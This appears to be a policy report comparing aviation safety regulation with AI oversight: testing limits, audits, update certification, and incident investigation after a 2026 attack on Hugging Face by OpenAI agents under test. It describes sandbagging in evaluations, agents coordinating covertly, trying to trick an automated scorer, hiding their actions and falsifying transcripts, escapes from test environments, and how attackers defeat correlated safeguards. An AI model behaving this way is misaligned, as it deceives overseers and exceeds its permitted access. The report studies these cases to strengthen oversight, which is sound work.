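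A large developer could automate that many tests, but the target is not very strict. A model that handled 100 million sessions a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day. The test sessions would also have to represent real use, which is difficult when customers keep finding new uses.

Aircraft engineers avoid impossibly long tests by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. An AI developer might try the same with a model and a separate filter that checks its answers. Suppose the model answers one in 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter misses one in 1,000 dangerous answers. If these failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets through. But wording that defeats the model's safeguards may also defeat the filter, especially if the developer trained both on similar data. If the filter misses one in ten of the dangerous answers the model gives, one dangerous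 request in 10,000 gets through, 100 times as many.

Using copies of the same model as backups does little to prevent failure, because the copies have identical weights and an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Aircraft of the same type also share software, so the faulty design of MCAS affected the whole 737 MAX fleet. The FAA relies on development assurance for complex software, but this method is hard to apply to a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than written requirements.

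The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, but attackers search for failures. An attacker who makes a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse the successful prompt or share it.

A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test. Some models might deliberately perform badly in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to become more likely as models grow more capable. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they would show only how the model behaves when tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal workings, but few outside evaluators have the necessary access.

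A regulator should therefore not accept a low failure rate in tests as enough evidence of safety. It could also require safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, an email scanner that checks links is unaffected by how persuasive the message is. Skilled testers can search for the worst failures, as security specialists do when they try to break into a client's network, and monitoring after release can catch some of what they miss. If experts cannot get a model to do a dangerous task even with its safeguards removed, the failure rate of those safeguards matters much less. None of these measures would let a regulator estimate the risk of failure as precisely as aviation can for hardware.

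### Immature standards

In a 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, compared regulating leading AI models to regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jet airliners existed. He said the debate about existential risk would be premature until researchers had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. According to Brundage and colleagues, industry leaders supported the law because they believed aviation "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action" on safety. The rules became much stricter after later disasters, including a 1956 crash at the Grand Canyon.

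The history supports regulating a technology before it matures, but it does not fully rebut LeCun's argument. The 1926 act covered aircraft that were already flying, and Congress did not try to write rules for jets. His comparison is a better argument against detailed rules for hypothetical systems than against rules for current ones. Some dangers are no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

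A more practical concern is whether anyone can yet audit AI properly. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Evaluators usually examined a model once, and companies often updated their systems without offering access for a new assessment. Evaluators also depended on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding.

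The paper proposes four levels of assurance to make clear how much an audit can establish:

| Level | What auditors would do | What the audit could establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system over weeks or a few months, with some internal information | Whether there are some kinds of error in the company's claims | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months reviewing systems and internal documents and interviewing staff | More about the company's practices, though fraud could escape notice | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
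| 3. High | Work with full access to the company's models over several years | Subtler errors and some attempts at deception | No |
| 4. Very high | Continuously verify models, computing hardware and management | Whether the company is engaged in significant deception | No |

Existing audits had reached the first level at best. METR, which evaluates AI models, did one such audit when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other evaluators, which could benefit from more demand for audits, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of current ones.

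Policy proposals have similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's blueprint for describing the limits it would place on state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods and danger thresholds the system would need.

Existing tests are still useful. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United States and Britain have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A test that finds a serious danger gives a regulator good reason to intervene, even though passing it would not prove the model safe. Current methods therefore support a power to block models better than they support a certificate of safety.

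### When an update becomes a new design

Under FAA certification rules, a change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength and reliability. Other changes are major and need closer review. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the company needs a new type certificate.

AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft manufacturers do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer may connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or rewrite its standing instructions without changing the weights. The paper recommends that every audit state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they no longer hold.

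Aviation regulators are already planning for this problem. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt during use. Its first approvals will focus on learned AI, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA's guidance requires companies to analyse any change to the hardware or software a model runs on and identify which evidence they must renew.

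An AI regulator could also classify changes by their effect. A new layout for a chatbot's website would need no review. A developer that added a tool, weakened a filter or fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of data) would have to repeat the relevant danger tests. If those tests showed a large increase in dangerous capabilities, the regulator would treat the model as a new design. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary at first. Developers might also split a large upgrade into several small ones to avoid a full review, but the regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review.

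The rules would also have to cover changes that customers make. In aviation, a company that makes a major modification to another manufacturer's aircraft can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which makes it responsible for showing that the modification is safe. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could have a similar duty. That duty would be hard to enforce for models whose weights are public, because anyone can download and modify them in private.

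A regulator must also know that the model it reviewed is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the audited and released models. This would serve much the same purpose as checking that each finished aircraft matches its approved design.

### Harm before release

Even a perfect review before public release could come too late, because developers can deploy a model inside the company months earlier. Brundage and colleagues note that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product. Thieves could also steal the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

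Aviation faces a similar problem, because a prototype has to fly before anyone can complete the evidence for its type certificate. The FAA therefore approves test flights separately. The company applies for an experimental certificate, stating the purpose of the flights, how many it expects to make and where. The flights must be over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, and the aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo for payment.

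A regulator could likewise require AI developers to get permission before testing a model that might be dangerous. Testing would begin on computers isolated from the internet, with few staff and strong protection against theft. As evidence of the model's safety improved, the regulator could allow it access to more tools and people. Isolation would have to be stricter than for a prototype aircraft tested over the sea, far from any city, because a model with an internet connection can reach computers anywhere.

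A prototype aircraft cannot carry paying passengers, so its manufacturer earns little from it until the FAA certifies it. An AI company, however, can immediately use an unreleased model to write code or conduct research. A regulator could allow limited testing but require a fuller review before the company relied on the model for ordinary work. The December draft of the SAFE AI Act takes a similar approach.

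Such a rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot easily see what a company runs on its own computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine how companies allocate their computing hardware, since gaps in those records could reveal an undisclosed training run or internal deployment.

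## Would accident investigation and incident reporting work for AI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.) OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were responsible, and probably no state law required it to report the attack. It invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, but limited what they could investigate. In aviation, the NTSB and the reporting schemes exist so that safety does not depend on a company's goodwill.

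### What developers have to report

Most public records of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage, including the AI Incident Database, whose founders modeled it on aviation's accident records. Such collections can reveal recurring kinds of harm, but they seldom contain enough information to establish a cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). An investigator would also need an AI agent's instructions, activity logs and recorded reasoning, which are usually private. In 2024 CSET proposed combining mandatory reports of serious incidents with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

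Any incident reporting scheme has to define an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that separates "incidents", which have caused harm, from "hazards", which could cause harm. This distinction is hard to make even after the event. For example, the monitor's entry on the July attack and similar cases, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), records actual breaches but justifies its label by citing the "potential dangers" of AI.

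California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but they do not have to tell the public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that laws in New York and Illinois define the term identically. Three of the four categories of incident apply only after someone has suffered harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

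Arnold and Llerena, who work at LawAI, object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law covers that incident. They would base the duty to report on how much governments could learn from an event. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. This would produce many more reports, so Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports brief and let companies combine some.

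Congress may lower the threshold. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody. So would "loss of control" of the model, which is not in the bill's list of definitions. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If lives were in imminent danger, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

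The bill would keep these reports confidential, as ASRS does. But pilots report to NASA, which has no power over them, whereas AI developers would report to the Commerce Department, which could also restrict their models. NASA also publishes individual reports, while the department would only have to give Congress an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, from which other developers might learn very little.

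Employees could also use the confidential channel, because it accepts reports from any member of the public. However, the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill does not protect whistleblowers. An AI researcher who reported their employer would risk losing their job and would have nothing like the protection ASRS gives pilots.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to what it believed was an isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the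 automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

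Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether OpenAI had to report any of this to California. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that it did not, partly because the law exempts safety tests. Arnold and Llerena consider the question open. The exemption covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. METR later found that they had, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. But OpenAI could still argue that an attack with limited damage did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

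A stricter deadline would not have brought the news out sooner, since OpenAI went public well within 72 hours of finding the evidence. Reports of earlier near misses might have helped more. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done the same. With a confidential reporting system, which airlines lacked before the 1974 crash near Dulles, AI developers could have warned one another about agents that coordinate without permission.

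### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Three researchers had spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned remedies would work. It also excluded the message boards in May and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

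An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have worked on different terms:

| | METR and Redwood | An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's invitation | An incident of a type defined in law |
| Preservation | OpenAI decided what to keep | The company must keep all relevant records |
| Subpoena | None | Can compel documents and testimony |
| Access | Six days on site, without use of the main model | Set by the needs of the investigation |
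| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The investigator publishes its findings, with legal protection for some secrets |

The limits on scope weakened METR and Redwood's investigation the most. After the door-panel accident in 2024, the NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's poor training and oversight of its staff, but METR and Redwood could not examine OpenAI's conduct that way. The main evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had failed comes from its own report, where the company admits that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this.

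METR is more positive and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The data eventually covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the main message board. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, except where noted in the report.

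But METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers worried that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an agency that did not need an invitation would not face this conflict.

### Who should investigate?

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. They published the proposal in the *Guardian* in September, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes it. The agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To reassure developers, Arnold and Llerena would let it investigate only after a clearly defined trigger, and only that incident. Its investigations would take priority over other agencies' so that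 a company did not face several at once.

METR has proposed a fuller version of its own work, in which developers would log every incident of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the researchers could run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects this to take weeks or months, so a shorter inquiry might establish the basic facts first. The scheme would need no new law, unlike Arnold and Llerena's agency, but a developer could refuse to take part.

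For now, the investigators with legal powers are mostly politicians and law enforcement. Senator Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), another senator asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from METR and Redwood. House Democrats have signalled more investigations (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they lack the engineers to reconstruct what 1,200 agents did.

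A permanent body could build that expertise. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes legislation from November that followed a series of technology outages. A review board would resemble the NTSB only if it could demand evidence and publish its findings without a company's consent.

### Secrets, lawsuits and crimes

Developers have good reasons to fear an investigator, since a detailed account of a model's training could help competitors and a description of an attack could help criminals. The METR report suggests that these problems are manageable. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. For the public version, OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations and required the researchers to paraphrase others, but readers can still follow what the agents did and why.

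Lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle, because an engineer's candid account could become evidence against the company. Congress could copy the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of civil trials. Victims would still need to be able to use the underlying logs and emails, because otherwise a developer could shield damaging evidence by handing it to the investigator. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information currently face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every large developer to report would reduce that disadvantage.

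Safety investigations would overlap with criminal ones more often in AI than in aviation. Breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime, so an agency investigating AI incidents might lose control of many of its most important investigations if it gave up the lead in criminal cases, as the NTSB does. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. Congress would have to let the safety investigation continue alongside a criminal one and decide whether prosecutors could use what employees told safety investigators.

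### Finding causes in a model

Investigators can run a model again after an attack, which they cannot do with a wrecked aircraft. Nobody can read the cause directly from the model's weights, but investigators could give it the same task many times, changing one condition at a time to see when the behaviour stops. METR would also like to train models with parts of the data removed to learn which parts contributed to the behaviour, though that could be very expensive for a frontier model.

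METR could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents in the July attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but an investigator should be able to run it in isolation. Even then, one agent tested alone might not repeat what hundreds had done together over several days.

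There was also too much evidence for three people to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A permanent agency could employ more people and check the results with another developer's models.

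METR estimates that agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more capable agents might hide their changes better. A duty to preserve evidence only after an incident would therefore come too late. Developers would need to keep continuous logs where agents cannot reach them, much as aircraft carry recorders on every flight.

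Despite these difficulties, investigators found contributing causes without explaining how the model's weights produced its behavior. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's analysis is consistent with this, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. A developer can remove impossible tasks and improve monitoring without knowing exactly how the model made its decisions. The NTSB cannot fully explain a pilot's decisions either, but it can recommend better training or clearer instruments.

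### When nobody acts on a warning

Aviation also shows that good reporting and investigation are not enough to prevent every accident. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The US aviation system had been collecting reports of near misses for decades.

According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the NTSB found several failures in the FAA's safety management system, the process the agency is supposed to use to identify and address risks. Air traffic controllers had brought up the FAA's voluntary reporting schemes for its own employees at the NTSB's hearings. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system* describes a bill that would have an expert panel examine whether those schemes work. The collision shows that a regulator can have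 channels for warnings and still fail to manage a serious risk, though it does not show that reporting is useless.

The response after the crash was also slow. More than a year later, Congress was still choosing between two bills. In February 2026, when one of them, the ROTOR Act, was stalled in the House, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that the accident would not have happened if it had been law. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that she urged Congress to act on the board's recommendations. The chair of the House transportation committee opposed the ROTOR Act because of its effects on private flying and helped write the competing bill, according to E&E News' *House committee leaders release air safety bill as alternative to 'ROTOR Act'* (2026).

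An AI investigator would have a harder time than the NTSB getting its recommendations adopted. The NTSB can address its recommendations to the FAA, which can order changes across the industry. No federal agency has equivalent authority over AI developers, so an investigator would mostly have to persuade the companies. Congress could at least require them to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline and explain any refusal.

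Information can also fail to reach the officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. A state official might learn about a dangerous model and be unable to tell the federal experts best placed to respond.

### If the first accident is a catastrophe

Engineers learned much of what they know about aviation safety from crashes. Each crash killed a limited number of people, so society could absorb the losses while engineers corrected the faults. Society might not get the chance to correct faults after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the researchers who investigated the July attack calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last.

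Near misses offer a partial answer, and AI has already had many. In May, two months before the July attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. The count does not measure how common such behaviour is, but the report gave developers a chance to study several elements of the attack before they occurred together.

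Near misses are useful only if someone notices them and they resemble later disasters. A developer can investigate an agent's escape if the agent leaves evidence, but a more capable one might not leave any. Some disasters may also happen without a milder incident first. If a model gave a terrorist the missing step for a biological weapon, the first visible sign might be the outbreak. For risks like these, developers and regulators have to look for the dangerous ability before anyone uses it.
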